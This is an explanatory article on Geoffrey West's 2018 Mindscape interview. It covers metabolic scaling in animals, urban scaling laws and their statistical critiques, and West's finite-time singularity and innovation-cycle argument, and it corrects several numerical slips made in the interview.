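# Geoffrey West on Sean Carroll's Mindscape: scaling laws, cities and the finite-time singularity

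## What did West say on Mindscape about size and the pace of life?

Geoffrey West is a theoretical physicist who worked on particle physics for about thirty years before he turned to the mathematics of animals and cities. He is a Distinguished Professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complex systems research in New Mexico, and was its president from 2005 to 2009. Sean Carroll, also a physicist, hosts Mindscape, a podcast of long conversations about science, philosophy and culture. West was the guest on its fifth episode, *Geoffrey West on Networks, Scaling, and the Pace of Life*, released on 16 July 2018.

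Elsewhere West has argued that accelerating growth heads toward a finite-time singularity, a definite future date at which a growth equation gives an infinite value. The transcript of the 2018 interview contains neither this argument nor his idea of innovation cycles, the periods between one major innovation that resets growth and the next. West mentions global sustainability once, as something that interests him, and Carroll says in his introduction that this kind of analysis is crucial for it. Carroll first discussed the singularity on the podcast in March 2024, in a solo episode he recorded after hearing West lecture at Johns Hopkins University.

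The 2018 conversation is mostly about animals, and it starts with how West, a particle physicist, came to study them. In the 1990s Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant American particle accelerator. West was then at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where colleagues were helping to build one of the collider's detectors. Around the same time he kept hearing that biology would be the science of the 21st century, and sometimes that nobody needed any more fundamental physics. He was also in his fifties, and the men in his family had died young, his father at 61 and his grandfather at 57.

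West responded, by his own account partly out of irritation and partly out of ignorance, by asking for the sort of calculation a physicist would expect to find in a biology textbook. He wanted to know why a human life lasts about 100 years. He had framed the question the same way that January in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2018), asking why the figure is 100 or 120 years and not 10 or a billion. The half-dozen or more textbooks he read had chapters on growth and reproduction but nothing on death. In the specialist literature he found many scaling laws, which biologists had collected in four books some years before. As far as he could tell, nobody had a theory of where the laws came from.

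### Scaling laws and Kleiber's law

A scaling law describes how a quantity changes as the size of a system changes. West's example for Carroll was a rectangle. Doubling the length of each side multiplies the area by four. Doing the same to a solid object multiplies its volume by eight. The general form is Y = Y0 × N^β, where N is the size of the system, Y is the quantity of interest and Y0 is a constant. The exponent β determines how much Y grows when size doubles. It is 2 for area against length and 3 for volume against length.

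An exponent of exactly 1 means that doubling the size doubles the quantity. If the exponent is below 1, the scaling is sublinear and larger systems have less of the quantity per unit of size, as with animals' food needs. If it is above 1, the scaling is superlinear and larger systems have more per unit of size, as with wages in cities, which West discussed late in the interview.

The best-known law of this kind in biology concerns metabolic rate, which West explained as how much food an animal needs each day to stay alive. In 1932 Max Kleiber, who worked on animal husbandry in California, fitted a curve relating metabolic rate to body mass to 13 measurements, ranging from a dove to a steer, and got an exponent of 0.74. Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems*, recount that he later promoted 3/4 instead, in part because it was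 easy to work out on a slide rule. Under Kleiber's law, the food an animal needs grows as its mass to the power 3/4.

To compare how much food two animals need, West cubed the ratio of their masses and then took the square root twice. An animal with twice the mass needs 2^(3/4), or about 1.68, times the food, which is about 68% more rather than 100% more. For an animal 10,000 times heavier, cubing gives a million million, the first square root gives a million and the second gives 1,000. It needs 1,000 times the food, so each gram uses a tenth of the energy.

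The regularity astonished West. He had expected a graph of metabolic rate against mass to show points scattered all over the page, because each species has its own evolutionary history and accidents. He also noticed that quarters kept appearing in the exponents, and the number four seemed to him fundamental to life in all its variety. Heart rate falls as mass to the power −1/4. The radius of the aorta grows as mass to the power 3/8, and he pointed out that an eighth is half a quarter.

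Carroll's favorite consequence was that animals of different sizes get about the same number of heartbeats in a lifetime. *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory* (Savage, Deeds and Fontana, 2008) includes lifespan among the biological times that rise roughly as mass to the 1/4. The number of heartbeats in a life is heart rate multiplied by lifespan, and M^(−1/4) × M^(1/4) = M^0 = 1, so mass drops out. If one animal is 10,000 times heavier than another, its heart beats a tenth as often and it lives ten times as long.

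The heartbeat totals come from Carroll's introduction to the episode, although he says he learned the human figure from West. A typical mammal gets about 1.5 billion beats in a lifetime. A modern human gets about 3 billion, or 75 years at roughly 76 beats a minute. Carroll suggested, half joking, that 1.5 billion might have been the human number too, before pasteurised milk and Obamacare. This factor of two gives a fair idea of how loose the rule is, and West himself warned that the lifespan data are noisy. Still, the exponents for heart rate and lifespan only need to be equal and opposite to cancel, so the rule could hold even if 3/4 turned out to be wrong.

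### Three principles and the number four

West had worked on the problem alone for most of a year when the vice president of the Santa Fe Institute called to say that a biologist there, the ecologist James Brown, wanted a physicist to help with scaling laws. Brown brought his student Brian Enquist (the transcript has "Brian Lindquist"), and the three met at the institute on Fridays. West explained mathematics he took for granted, while the other two taught him which parts of the biology mattered. They took almost another year to work out the theory. *Science* published it on 4 April 1997 as West, Brown and Enquist's *A general model for the origin of allometric scaling laws in biology*. Biologists use "allometric" to describe scaling with body size.

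The starting point is that a large body has a supply problem. It has to feed trillions of cells, and it does so through branching networks such as the blood vessels, which run from one aorta down to a multitude of capillaries. West gave Carroll three principles that constrain these networks:

- The network fills space. Every cell needs blood, so a capillary has to end near every cell.
- The end units do not change with body size. Evolution reuses its building blocks, and an elephant's capillaries are much like a dog's.
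- The heart spends as little energy as possible on pumping. An animal that saves energy on staying alive has more left for offspring.

West left out the algebra on the podcast, but a simplified version is short. If the larger of two mammals has 8 times as many capillaries as the smaller, it delivers and uses 8 times the energy, because all capillaries carry the same flow.

The heart's pulse travels down the arteries as a wave. Wherever a vessel splits, part of the wave reflects back and wastes some of the heart's work, unless the branches together have the same cross-section as the parent vessel. If they match at every split, the total cross-section stays constant all the way down, so an animal with 8 times as many capillaries needs an aorta with 8 times the cross-section. Its aorta is also twice as long, because the vessels have to fill a three-dimensional body and the aorta's length therefore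 grows as the cube root of the number of capillaries.

An aorta with 8 times the cross-sectional area and twice the length holds 16 times the blood. The large vessels hold most of an animal's blood, so the whole animal has about 16 times as much. Blood volume in mammals is proportional to body mass, so the animal is 16 times as heavy. It needs 8 times the food, which fits the 3/4 power because 16^(3/4) is 8. Blood flow also grows as mass to the 3/4, but the volume the heart pumps per beat grows in proportion to mass, so heart rate must fall as mass to the −1/4.

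This also explains what West called "three plus one". Mass grows as the number of capillaries to the power 1 + 1/3, or 4/3, so the number of capillaries grows as mass to the power 3/4. The 1/3 comes from the three dimensions of space. West told Carroll that in six dimensions the three would become six and the plus one would stay, making the exponent 6/7. His explanation of the extra one was looser. Optimisation makes the networks fractal, so a part resembles the whole, as a branch cut from a tree looks like a small tree. Fractal geometry can raise a system's effective dimension by at most one, and natural selection has produced the full increase. In *The Fourth Dimension of Life*, West, Brown and Enquist (1999) had already described such networks as in effect a fourth spatial dimension.

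The account covers energy supply. In the interview, West did not extend it to death, the question he had begun with.

### The dispute over 3/4

Carroll's questions were friendly and didn't reveal that biologists and physicists had been arguing about both the exponent and its derivation for most of two decades. The rival exponent, 2/3, is older than Kleiber's 3/4. Warm-blooded animals lose heat through their surface, and surface area grows as mass to the 2/3, so metabolic rate may too. An animal 10,000 times heavier than another would need about 460 times the food under the 2/3 exponent and 1,000 times under Kleiber's.

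Dodds, Rothman and Weitz (2001), in *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, took 2/3 as the default exponent and tested whether the data justified rejecting it. They found an exponent of 0.668 for 357 mammal species of up to 10 kg and 0.664 for 398 bird species. Both results were compatible with 2/3 and ruled out 3/4. Including larger mammals (391 species in total) raised the mammal exponent to 0.710, which fits neither fraction. They concluded that no single exponent describes mammals, and so did not propose a 2/3 law, but they had only 34 species above 10 kg and were cautious about interpreting those data.

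In 2010, Kolokotrones and colleagues offered a way to reconcile the two camps. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but they found that the mammal data curve upwards. According to *The relationship between body mass and field metabolic rate*, studies of small mammals had been reporting slopes near 2/3 and studies of large ones slopes near 3/4 because each covered a different part of the same curve.

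The bend is a problem for West's theory, which predicts one in the opposite direction. In narrow vessels friction matters more than reflected waves, and the most efficient design there has a total cross-section that grows at each split. Where that design prevails, metabolic rate grows in proportion to mass, with an exponent of 1. Small animals have proportionally more of these vessels. West, Brown and Enquist estimate that in a 3-gram shrew, friction dominates from just beyond the aorta. The model's exponent should therefore rise towards 1 as animals get smaller, but in the data it falls towards 2/3.

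Savage and colleagues calculated that the model gives an exponent of exactly 3/4 only for an infinitely large animal, and that it predicts 0.81 over the real range of mammals. They thought many of the published criticisms misguided, in particular the complaint that the theory can only produce an exponent of 3/4, and they treated the mismatch as a reason to add more biological detail to the model. *Branching principles of animal and plant networks identified by combining extensive data* later reported that real vessels split unevenly, and that including this detail raises the predicted exponents further.

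Other critics challenged the mathematics. Dodds and colleagues repeated the energy minimisation for pulsing blood and found that the equations gave the vessel walls a negative thickness. A reasonable correction led to 6/7 instead of 3/4. One can still get 3/4 by assuming a space-filling network with a constant cross-section, but the constant cross-section was supposed to be derived from West's third principle. In 2004, Kozłowski and Konarzewski called the model mathematically incorrect and biologically unjustified. Brown, West and Enquist replied that the pair had misread the paper and made serious mistakes of their own. The critics were right on at least one point. The 1997 paper said the minimisation proved that every vessel splits into the same number of branches, but Savage and colleagues accept that it does not.

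In *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law and the Generalized Metabolic Scaling Theorem*, Marchesi (2026) argues that the 1997 derivation fails under its own geometric assumptions, and instead derives the 3/4 exponent from the physics of pulse waves. That would preserve the exponent and much of West's intuition about the arteries. But the new theory predicts that the exponent rises to about 0.9 in small mammals, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.66 that Ilker and colleagues found for mammals under 10 kg.

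In the Physics Today interview, West defended his theory in general terms as an idealised baseline, like much of physics, and said the interesting work is seeing how a particular system departs from it. That is reasonable for mammals. In the broadest recent review, published in March 2026, Ilker and colleagues put mammals' exponent at 0.73 and found that body size explains most of the variation in energy use per gram.

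The defence is harder to accept for West's wider claim on Mindscape that the same laws hold for trees, birds and insects. In the review's data, the exponent is 0.66 for birds and 0.8 for cold-blooded animals with a great deal of scatter, and metabolic rate is roughly proportional to mass across the range from bacteria to whales. The reviewers call a single power law for all of biology "too reductive", and Glazier (2022), in *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law*, counts hundreds of studies in which the exponent varies systematically.

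One of the clearest examples of 3/4 scaling in the review is a single species of flatworm, which grows when it feeds and shrinks when it starves. Each of its cells uses about the same energy whatever the worm's size. Larger worms store more fuel per cell, so their mass rises faster than their metabolism. This, rather than the branching of vessels, makes the exponent very near 3/4.

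## Why do cities speed up as they grow?

West recalled on Mindscape that he came to cities through a talk he gave at the Santa Fe Institute about his biological work on animals. Afterward, a couple of social scientists told him they were sure the work could help explain cities. He had begun to wonder about that himself, since a city also supplies many users through networks.

West said nobody had collected scaling laws for cities as biologists had for animals, so he and his new collaborators had to find the data. They began with petrol stations. In four European countries, the number of stations grew more slowly than population, with an exponent of about 0.85. Later the physicist Luis Bettencourt and the urban economist José Lobo joined the group. According to West, they found the same exponent around the world, for petrol stations and for all the other infrastructure they could get figures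 on, including roads, power lines and water pipes.

*Power Laws in Urban Supply Networks, Social Systems, and Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2009), by Helbing, Kühnert, West and colleagues, describes the European work. A petrol station in a large town serves more drivers and sells more fuel each month, so the town needs fewer stations per person. The number of post offices and pharmacies grows in proportion to population, probably because people want one within walking distance and governments often regulate them. The number of restaurants grows faster than the population.

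West was most interested in quantities that have no counterpart in animals, such as the number of restaurants. He told Carroll that wages, rents, patents, crime and AIDS cases all scale superlinearly, with an exponent of about 1.15. He attributed this to feedback in social networks, in which contact between people produces ideas and wealth, and the city encourages still more contact. He called the city perhaps our greatest invention, "a machine that brings us together". Most of the conversations it makes possible lead nowhere, he said, but now and then one leads to the theory of relativity or to Google. Unlike larger animals, which live more slowly, larger cities have a faster pace of life, and Carroll was delighted that people in them even walk faster.

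### The 15% mistake

West said the social quantities increase by about 15% with every doubling of a city's population. This confuses the exponent with a percentage. With an exponent of 1.15, doubling the population multiplies the total by 2^1.15, or about 2.22, which is about 11% more per person. A gain of 15% per person would need an exponent of 1.20.

For infrastructure, 2^0.85 is about 1.80, so a city with twice the population needs about 80% more infrastructure, or about 10% less per person. When explaining petrol stations, West said that it needs "only" 85%. He presumably meant 85% more, which is slightly too high. ENN, an environmental news site, gives the correct figure in a report on a rival theory, in which Carlos Molinero and Stefan Thurner derive the exponents from the geometry of cities. In ENN's example, a city that grows from 100,000 to 200,000 people goes from 20 petrol stations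 to 36.

The slip is common, and the paper *Universities Scale Like Cities* (2013) repeats it. The error grows with the difference in city size. With an exponent of 1.15, a city 100 times larger than another has twice as much per person, whereas a 15% increase per doubling would give it two and a half times as much.

### The published exponents

West co-wrote *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007), which published the data behind most of what he told Carroll. The paper treats a city as a labour market, meaning an urban core and the surrounding districts that send it many commuters. Some of its exponents follow, each with the change per person it implies when population doubles.

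| Quantity | Country and year | Exponent (95% interval) | Change per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | US, 2001 | 1.27 (1.25–1.29) | +21% |
| New AIDS cases | US, 2002–03 | 1.23 (1.18–1.29) | +17% |
| Serious crimes | US, 2003 | 1.16 (1.11–1.18) | +12% |
| Total wages | US, 2002 | 1.12 (1.09–1.13) | +9% |
| Total housing | US, 1990 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) | 0% |
| Electrical cables | Germany, 2002 | 0.87 (0.82–0.92) | −9% |
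| Road surface | Germany, 2002 | 0.83 (0.74–0.92) | −11% |
| Petrol stations | US, 2001 | 0.77 (0.74–0.81) | −15% |

As West described, social quantities have exponents above 1, infrastructure has exponents below 1, and basic household needs grow in step with population. But the exponents vary more than he suggested. Of the four social quantities, only crime has an interval that includes 1.15, and the interval for American petrol stations excludes 0.85. According to the paper itself, cities have no simple equivalent of biology's quarter powers. Walking speed, already a per-person figure, had an exponent of 0.09, so people walk about 6% faster with each doubling of population.

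### Bettencourt's derivation

Carroll asked West in 2018 whether cities had a theory as developed as the one for organisms, and West said they did not. *The Origins of Scaling in Cities* (Bettencourt, 2013) had already proposed a theory of cities, which Bettencourt explained on episode 362 of Mindscape, released on 27 July 2026.

He starts with a crude model of a city as a circle of scattered houses without roads. The effort of getting around depends on the distance across, which grows as A^(1/2), where A is the city's area. The number of people a resident meets depends on density, N/A, where N is the population. People will only stay if the encounters are worth the travel, so he assumes the two grow at the same rate. If N/A grows as A^(1/2), then N grows as A^(3/2), so area grows as N^(2/3) and density as N^(1/3). The total number of encounters is the population multiplied by the number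 per person, so it grows as N^(4/3).

Suppose one city has 64 times the population of another. It covers 16 times the land, so it is four times as wide and four times as dense. Each resident pays four times as much for travel and meets four times as many people.

This effect is too large. An exponent of 4/3 means 26% more per person with every doubling of population, well above the published figures for wages or crime. The crude city would also jam as it filled up with houses, so Bettencourt gives it roads. Each newcomer needs enough new street to reach the neighbours. In the larger city, density has quadrupled, so neighbours are half as far apart and each person needs half as much street. The street network therefore grows 32-fold while the population grows 64-fold, which doubles the number of people per stretch of street. Since people move and meet in the streets and not across the whole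 land area, a resident of the larger city meets twice as many people, not four times as many.

In general, the street network grows as N^(5/6) and encounters grow as N^(7/6). The excess over simple proportion has fallen from 1/3 to 1/6.

The cost of travel has to fall too, and the hierarchy of roads lowers it. Local streets feed larger roads, which feed highways. In the example, the main roads have 32 times the total width and carry 64 times the traffic, so each lane is twice as busy and moving one person costs about twice as much. Without the hierarchy, the cost would have quadrupled. Costs and benefits now rise at the same rate, and the theory sets no upper limit on the size of a city. Bettencourt tells his students to look for the hierarchy from an aeroplane window. Traffic is both denser and faster on a highway than on a side street, so highways jam easily when something slows the traffic.

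The excess of 1/6 is the source of the "16%" per doubling that Bettencourt quoted to Carroll, but the correct figure is 12%. The 1/6 depends on cities being roughly flat. Carroll liked the idea that innovation would scale differently in a space colony that filled three dimensions, and the formula in the 2013 paper gives an excess of 1/12 there, or about 6% per doubling.

American roads fit the theory well, with an exponent of 0.849 against a predicted 0.833. Economic output fits less well, because the theory predicts 1.167 and the measured exponent for American metropolitan areas was 1.126, with an interval whose upper end is 1.149. Bettencourt wrote that most urban systems with reliable data confirm the simplest predictions "almost exactly", which somewhat overstates the fit for economic output.

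Carroll objected that he does not meet people at random. Bettencourt agreed that the assumption works only as an average over the whole city. He added that large cities are also productive because people there can specialise, and a specialist becomes much better at one thing than a generalist does. That is plausible, but the derivation of 1/6 does not include it. The derivation counts encounters and assumes that the average encounter is worth the same in a city of any size.

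### Ancient cities

The most interesting test comes from the Americas, where the first people to arrive were hunter-gatherers and their descendants invented cities without copying those of Europe, Asia or Africa. Bettencourt told Carroll that the archaeologist Scott Ortman had a good survey of settlements in pre-Columbian Mexico, made before Mexico City spread over them, and that their layout followed the same scaling. Economic output was harder to measure because the Aztecs used cocoa beans and cloth instead of proper money, so Ortman looked at monument construction, which also grew faster than population.

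Rome is a weaker case. Bettencourt called the exponents for Roman cities "slightly different" and put the excess nearer to one-third. He thinks this is because Roman infrastructure didn't reach every house and the cities had large, dense blocks. The explanation is reasonable, since the crude model without a road network predicts one-third. But that would mean 26% more per person with each doubling instead of 12%, which is more than a slight difference. Because the theory can fit either number, the Roman data don't strongly support it without separate evidence about Roman streets.

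### Where a city ends

Bettencourt told Carroll that the numbers are similar in almost every country his group has measured. He said the exponent is somewhat lower and less certain in countries with few cities and one that dominates, such as the United Kingdom. The best-known challenge to universality comes from the United Kingdom.

In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) studied England and Wales using many definitions of a city. They took 8,850 wards, which are small census districts, and joined neighbouring wards that exceeded a chosen population density. They then added outlying wards that sent more than a chosen share of their commuters to the city. By varying both thresholds and the minimum size of a city, they produced more than 20,000 maps.

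Arcaute and colleagues found that total income grew roughly in proportion to population wherever they drew city boundaries. So did most other indicators, including several expected to be superlinear. The result for patents depended on the minimum city size. When they counted every city of more than 10,000 people, the exponent was above 1, but when they raised the minimum to 50,000, they could no longer rule out simple proportion. Some cities of more than 180,000 people produced no patents in ten years, while Cambridge and Guildford produced far more than their size would suggest.

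Other work has found the same sensitivity. *Paradoxical Interpretations of Urban Scaling Laws* (2015) compared two official definitions of a city, one based on the built-up area and one on how people use it, and found that some quantities moved from one scaling regime to another. *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019), a review, rightly argued that the exact exponent may not matter much, but whether it is above or below 1 does, and that this should not depend on where someone draws the boundary. *Hyperscaling of spatial fluctuations constrains the development of urban populations* (April 2026) listed reviews and large studies in which exponents shift with boundaries or between continents.

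Bettencourt answers that some boundaries are better than others. He thinks of a city as the people who travel to interact with one another, which is close to the US Census definition. *Geometry and Geography of Complex Networks* (2025) partly supports him, reporting that functional definitions like this tend to give more accurate scaling laws. But this doesn't explain away the English and Welsh results, because Arcaute and colleagues also tried metropolitan areas with the customary 30% commuting threshold and still found mostly linear scaling.

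Bettencourt and Lobo replied more directly in *Urban Scaling in Europe* (2015), using a new definition of urban areas common to the whole continent. They found approximate agreement with the theory in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK, but conceded that each country has too few cities, which vary too much, for strong conclusions. The scaling relations emerged clearly when they pooled the countries, which makes a good case for a European average but leaves open how closely any single country follows it.

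### What the statistics can show

Even with agreed boundaries, a straight line on a graph may be weaker evidence of an effect of size than it looks. A city with 100 times the people of another will have roughly 100 times the income whether or not size makes anyone richer, so total income plotted against population will fall near a straight line. In the 2007 data, population accounted for 96% of the variation in total wages (measured on logarithmic scales) and 99% of the variation in housing, even though housing per person does not change with city size.

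Shalizi (2011) made this criticism in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* after re-analysing output and income in American cities. He found that size predicted relatively little of the variation between them, and he could not tell from the data whether the relationship was a power law or another curve, such as a logarithmic one. He attributed the remaining advantage of large cities to their concentration of specialist services, where each worker adds a lot of value. Bettencourt could accept much of this explanation, since he thinks cities bring about specialisation.

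He and his colleagues replied in *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) that other curves fit most urban data well "but not better", so other models may be viable alongside power laws (quoted in *The benefits and costs of agglomeration*, 2024). This is a fair defence of using power laws to describe cities, but it gives less support to a theory that predicts a particular exponent, because a logarithmic curve doesn't have one.

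Researchers usually estimate the exponent by taking logarithms and fitting the line that minimises the squared errors. Leitão and colleagues pointed out in *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016) that urban data have large and uneven fluctuations, and proposed modelling these explicitly before testing whether the exponent differs from 1. *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024), summarising their work, notes that the estimate can change with the statistical model.

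The most serious statistical objection is that productive people may tend to move to large cities. Those cities would then be richer per person even if their size had no effect on anyone's income, and data from a single year can't separate the two explanations. Kirkley (2026), in *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, proved more generally that if each city may have its own baseline level of income, no analysis of one year's data can establish even that the exponent differs from 1.

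Kirkley studied 381 American metropolitan areas. The usual comparison between cities gave an income exponent of 1.071, or about 5% more income per person with each doubling of population. Following the same cities over 51 years gave 1.013, which is compatible with no effect. He thinks the gap is consistent with productive workers and businesses gathering in large cities. Bettencourt acknowledged on Mindscape that such sorting may explain part of the effect. If Kirkley's estimates are right, it could explain most of it, at least for American incomes. But his method assumes that a city's income does not influence its later growth, which is a strong assumption because people move for better wages.

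Another new result, from *Superlinear cities, finite limits* (October 2026), challenges Bettencourt's claim that costs and benefits keep pace. In 102 Australian urban areas, average rent per renting household and estimated daily commuting distance both rise faster with city size than average income per earner. In Bettencourt's theory, the rent for a given area of land grows as N^(1/2), but each person has less land, so rent per person should rise at about the same rate as income. He told Carroll that people in larger cities earn more, spend more and roughly break even. If costs instead outpace benefits as in the Australian data, cities have characteristic sizes after all, even though their total income still grows faster than their population.

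### Advice for planners

In the 2013 paper, Bettencourt suggested that Riverside, California, and Brownsville, Texas, would benefit from more mobility or density, because their residents seemed to mix less than would be best for their economies. Bridgeport, Connecticut, was prosperous but had high transport costs, and he suggested it might gain from more compact living or more efficient transport.

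West was more cautious, telling Carroll that he often talked with policymakers, urban geographers and economists but was reluctant to make explicit recommendations. He made an exception for planning itself, which he said works by rule of thumb. After one of his talks, someone whose company was building a town of 15,000 people told him they had not known that any of this research existed.

He considered almost all planned cities failures, including Brasília, Canberra and Islamabad. Even Washington, he said, had taken a long time to become a real city. He feared that China was repeating the mistake on a much larger scale, with several hundred new cities to build in 25 years.

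West gave no measurements for Brasília or Canberra to support this verdict, although he had helped develop a way to make them. *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2010), which West co-wrote, argues that ordinary per-person rankings mix up the general effects of size with a city's own successes and failures. A fairer test compares each city with what one would expect for its population.

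## Why would growth run into a singularity, and can innovation prevent it?

People in larger cities earn more on average, so a growing city has more and more to spend on further growth. West argues that this feedback leads to a finite-time singularity, which innovation can only postpone. He and his co-authors made this argument in the 2007 paper that published the urban exponents. West developed it in his 2017 book *Scale* and has since repeated it in talks and interviews.

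### The growth equation

In the 2007 paper, a city spends its income in two ways. It maintains the people it already has, at a cost of R per person per year, and it adds new people, at a cost of E each. Income follows the scaling law Y0 × N^β, where N is the population, so Bettencourt and colleagues write:

Y0 × N^β = R × N + E × dN/dt

Here dN/dt is the number of people the city adds per year. Rearranging gives the growth equation:

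dN/dt = (Y0/E) × N^β − (R/E) × N

The first term is income and the second is upkeep. Upkeep grows in proportion to population, so the outcome depends on how fast income grows.

- If β is below 1, upkeep catches up with income. Growth slows and stops at a population of (Y0/R)^(1/(1−β)). Animals grow this way, and the paper reports that the equation fits their growth very well.
- If β equals 1, income and upkeep stay in the same ratio. As long as income is the larger, the city grows exponentially, at a constant rate of (Y0 − R)/E.
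- If β is above 1 and income exceeds upkeep, every new inhabitant increases the surplus per person. The growth rate keeps rising, and the population becomes infinite at a finite date. If income starts out below upkeep, the city shrinks instead.

The paper's main text prints the condition for infinite growth the wrong way round, but its supplement has it right.

The third case is easiest to follow if we ignore upkeep. Suppose β is 1.15 and a city starts out growing 2% a year. If the rate stayed at 2%, every tenfold increase would take 115 years. But the rate rises with size, so the first tenfold increase takes only 97 years, the second 69 and the third 49. Each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them would take only 333 years in total.

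The time left before the singularity is 1/((β − 1) × g), where g is the current growth rate. Here that is 1/(0.15 × 0.02), or about 333 years. A city that starts ten times larger with the same constants grows by 2.8% a year and reaches its singularity in about 236 years.

### Innovation cycles

Bettencourt and colleagues expect a city to run short of resources before its size becomes infinite, then stagnate and collapse. The equation alone can't produce this decline, because a city with a surplus keeps growing. The shortage has to come from outside the equation, by cutting income or raising costs.

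According to the paper, an innovation large enough to change the constants can avert the singularity by starting a new cycle with a later one. But each cycle starts with a larger population N than the last, and the time before its singularity falls as 1/N^(β−1), so each innovation has to follow more quickly than the one before. In the example, the first cycle has 333 years, one that starts with ten times the population has 236, and one that starts with a hundred times has 167.

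Around the time the world's population passed 7 billion, West told a conference that people would eventually need the equivalent of an industrial revolution every year, the Santa Fe Institute reported. He said on Nate Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification, that innovation only postpones the problem and that the constant speeding up ends in "a socioeconomic heart attack".

An innovation that leaves the constants unchanged doesn't postpone the singularity, because the city stays on the same growth curve. To postpone it without shrinking the city or changing β, an innovation has to slow growth, at least at first, and the length of the next cycle depends on how much it does so. Suppose an innovation arrives when the city in the example has grown tenfold. If it lowers growth from 2.8% to 2%, the next cycle again lasts 333 years. If it lowers growth only to 2.4%, the next cycle lasts 278 years.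 The paper says the time between cycles "necessarily decreases" as population grows, but this is true only if each innovation undoes only part of the speed-up that growth has added.

Even with unchanged constants, the cycles shorten slowly. At an exponent of 1.15, the population has to grow about 100-fold to halve the time available. Going from a revolution every 50 years to one every year takes more than five halvings, so the population would have to become more than ten billion times larger. Population growth in this model would therefore never produce West's yearly industrial revolution, which may be a vivid way of making the point.

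### Cycle times and the history of New York

Bettencourt and colleagues estimate that a large city typically has "a few decades" before the singularity, and that a city of a million has about 50 years. They assume that E is about 20 times R, meaning that raising a productive adult takes 20 years of upkeep.

The estimate depends heavily on assumptions the paper doesn't state. Its approximate formula leaves out the ratio of R to Y0, which amounts to setting the two equal, and gives 50 years if β is 1.1. A city of a million with those constants would be growing by about 15% a year. For a city growing by 2% a year, the full formula with the same 20 years of upkeep gives about 250 years if β is 1.1 and 167 years if it is 1.15. The "few decades" estimate therefore applies to a city growing extraordinarily fast.

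The paper's historical evidence is mainly New York's population from 1780 to 2004. Its growth rate rose in several bursts, separated by brief slowdowns, and the bursts became shorter. The authors calculated a singularity date for each burst and compared the time left until that date with the population when the burst began. An exponent of 1.09 fitted the results well. Citing other people's work, they added that waves of technological change and the growth of world population showed the same pattern.

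The New York exponent, 1.09, is at least plausible, since it is at the bottom edge of the range the same paper gives for American wages. But with that exponent, a cycle that starts with ten times the population is only about 19% shorter, and a difference that small is hard to establish from the history of one city.

It is also unclear what evidence would count against the theory. In the paper, a major innovation is whatever resets growth, so continued growth implies that an innovation came in time, and collapse implies that none did. An early slowdown fits the theory too, because according to the paper real cycles must be shorter than the calculated time. A proper test would list the major innovations before looking at the population data, and estimate the constants from economic records. The theory would then fail if the slowdowns came at the wrong times or if the intervals between innovations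 didn't shrink.

Bursts of accelerating growth don't show that a singularity lies ahead, either. A growth rate that rises by one percentage point every century increases forever but never becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI whose mathematics applies more widely, makes this distinction and argues that, outside the simplest equations, a finite stretch of data can't settle whether growth will lead to a singularity. It also finds that a singularity is much harder to reach when each round of feedback takes time, because the rounds then have to shrink towards zero length. Births can't meet this condition, because children take about 20 years to become productive. A city can add migrants faster, but only until no one is left elsewhere to move there.

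### Comparing cities is not following one city

The growth equation describes one city over time, but West and his colleagues measured the exponent β by comparing many cities at about the same date. Using that value in the equation assumes that a small city will come to resemble today's large ones as it grows.

Depersin and Barthelemy tested this assumption in *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities* (2017), using traffic delays in 101 American cities from 1982 to 2014. Pooling all the cities and years gave an exponent of 1.36 for total delay against the number of drivers, but hardly any city followed that curve. About 30% had their own power law, with an average exponent of 2.46. Another 40% or so switched abruptly from one pattern to another, often with delay per driver levelling off. In Albuquerque, it fell as the number of drivers rose.

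They also found that two cities could have the same number of drivers and the same delay, then change in different ways. The delay therefore depended on a city's history as well as its size. If income behaves like this, no fixed Y0 and β can describe a city's future, and the calculated singularity date means little. But income may behave differently from traffic, since new roads can change congestion quickly.

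*Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) extended the criticism to land and wages. In a sample of 19 cities, each city's built-up area grew roughly in proportion to its population, though density sometimes changed along the way. Across the same cities at a single date, area scaled with population with an exponent of only 0.5 to 0.7, because larger cities were denser. A scaling curve can therefore appear across cities even when no single city follows it as it grows.

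For wages in 363 American metropolitan areas between 1969 and 2015, the exponent across cities stayed close to 1.13, while the average exponent within cities was between 4 and 5. Taken at face value, an exponent of 4.5 would put the singularity 14 years away for a city growing by 2% a year. The high exponent within cities probably arises because wages rise for reasons unrelated to city size, such as national economic growth. If a city's population grows by 1% a year and its total wages by 5%, the calculation gives an exponent of about 5 even if size has no effect on pay. According to Marquis and Barthelemy, Bettencourt and co-authors had made a similar point in 2020, warning that exponents measured over time can become very large when the data contain strong trends.

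That reply deals with the 4 or 5, but it doesn't show that 1.15 is the right exponent for one city's growth. With Kirkley's within-city estimate of 1.013 and growth of 2% a year, the singularity would be about 3,800 years away.

### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

The most famous forecast of this kind comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve reached infinity at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026 (von Foerster's birthday), give or take five and a half years.

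Von Foerster and colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, reasoned much as West does. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster's group argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions. They in effect play as one team against nature, so a larger population may live better and grow faster. The resulting equation is West's without the upkeep term and with an exponent of about 2 instead of 1.15. Its solution is N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99, where N is the population and t is the year.

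The forecast did well for decades. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that world population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. But the curve required growth of about 3% a year by then and 29% a year by mid-2023, when it predicted a population of about 54 billion. The World Bank's figure for 2023 is 8.06 billion.

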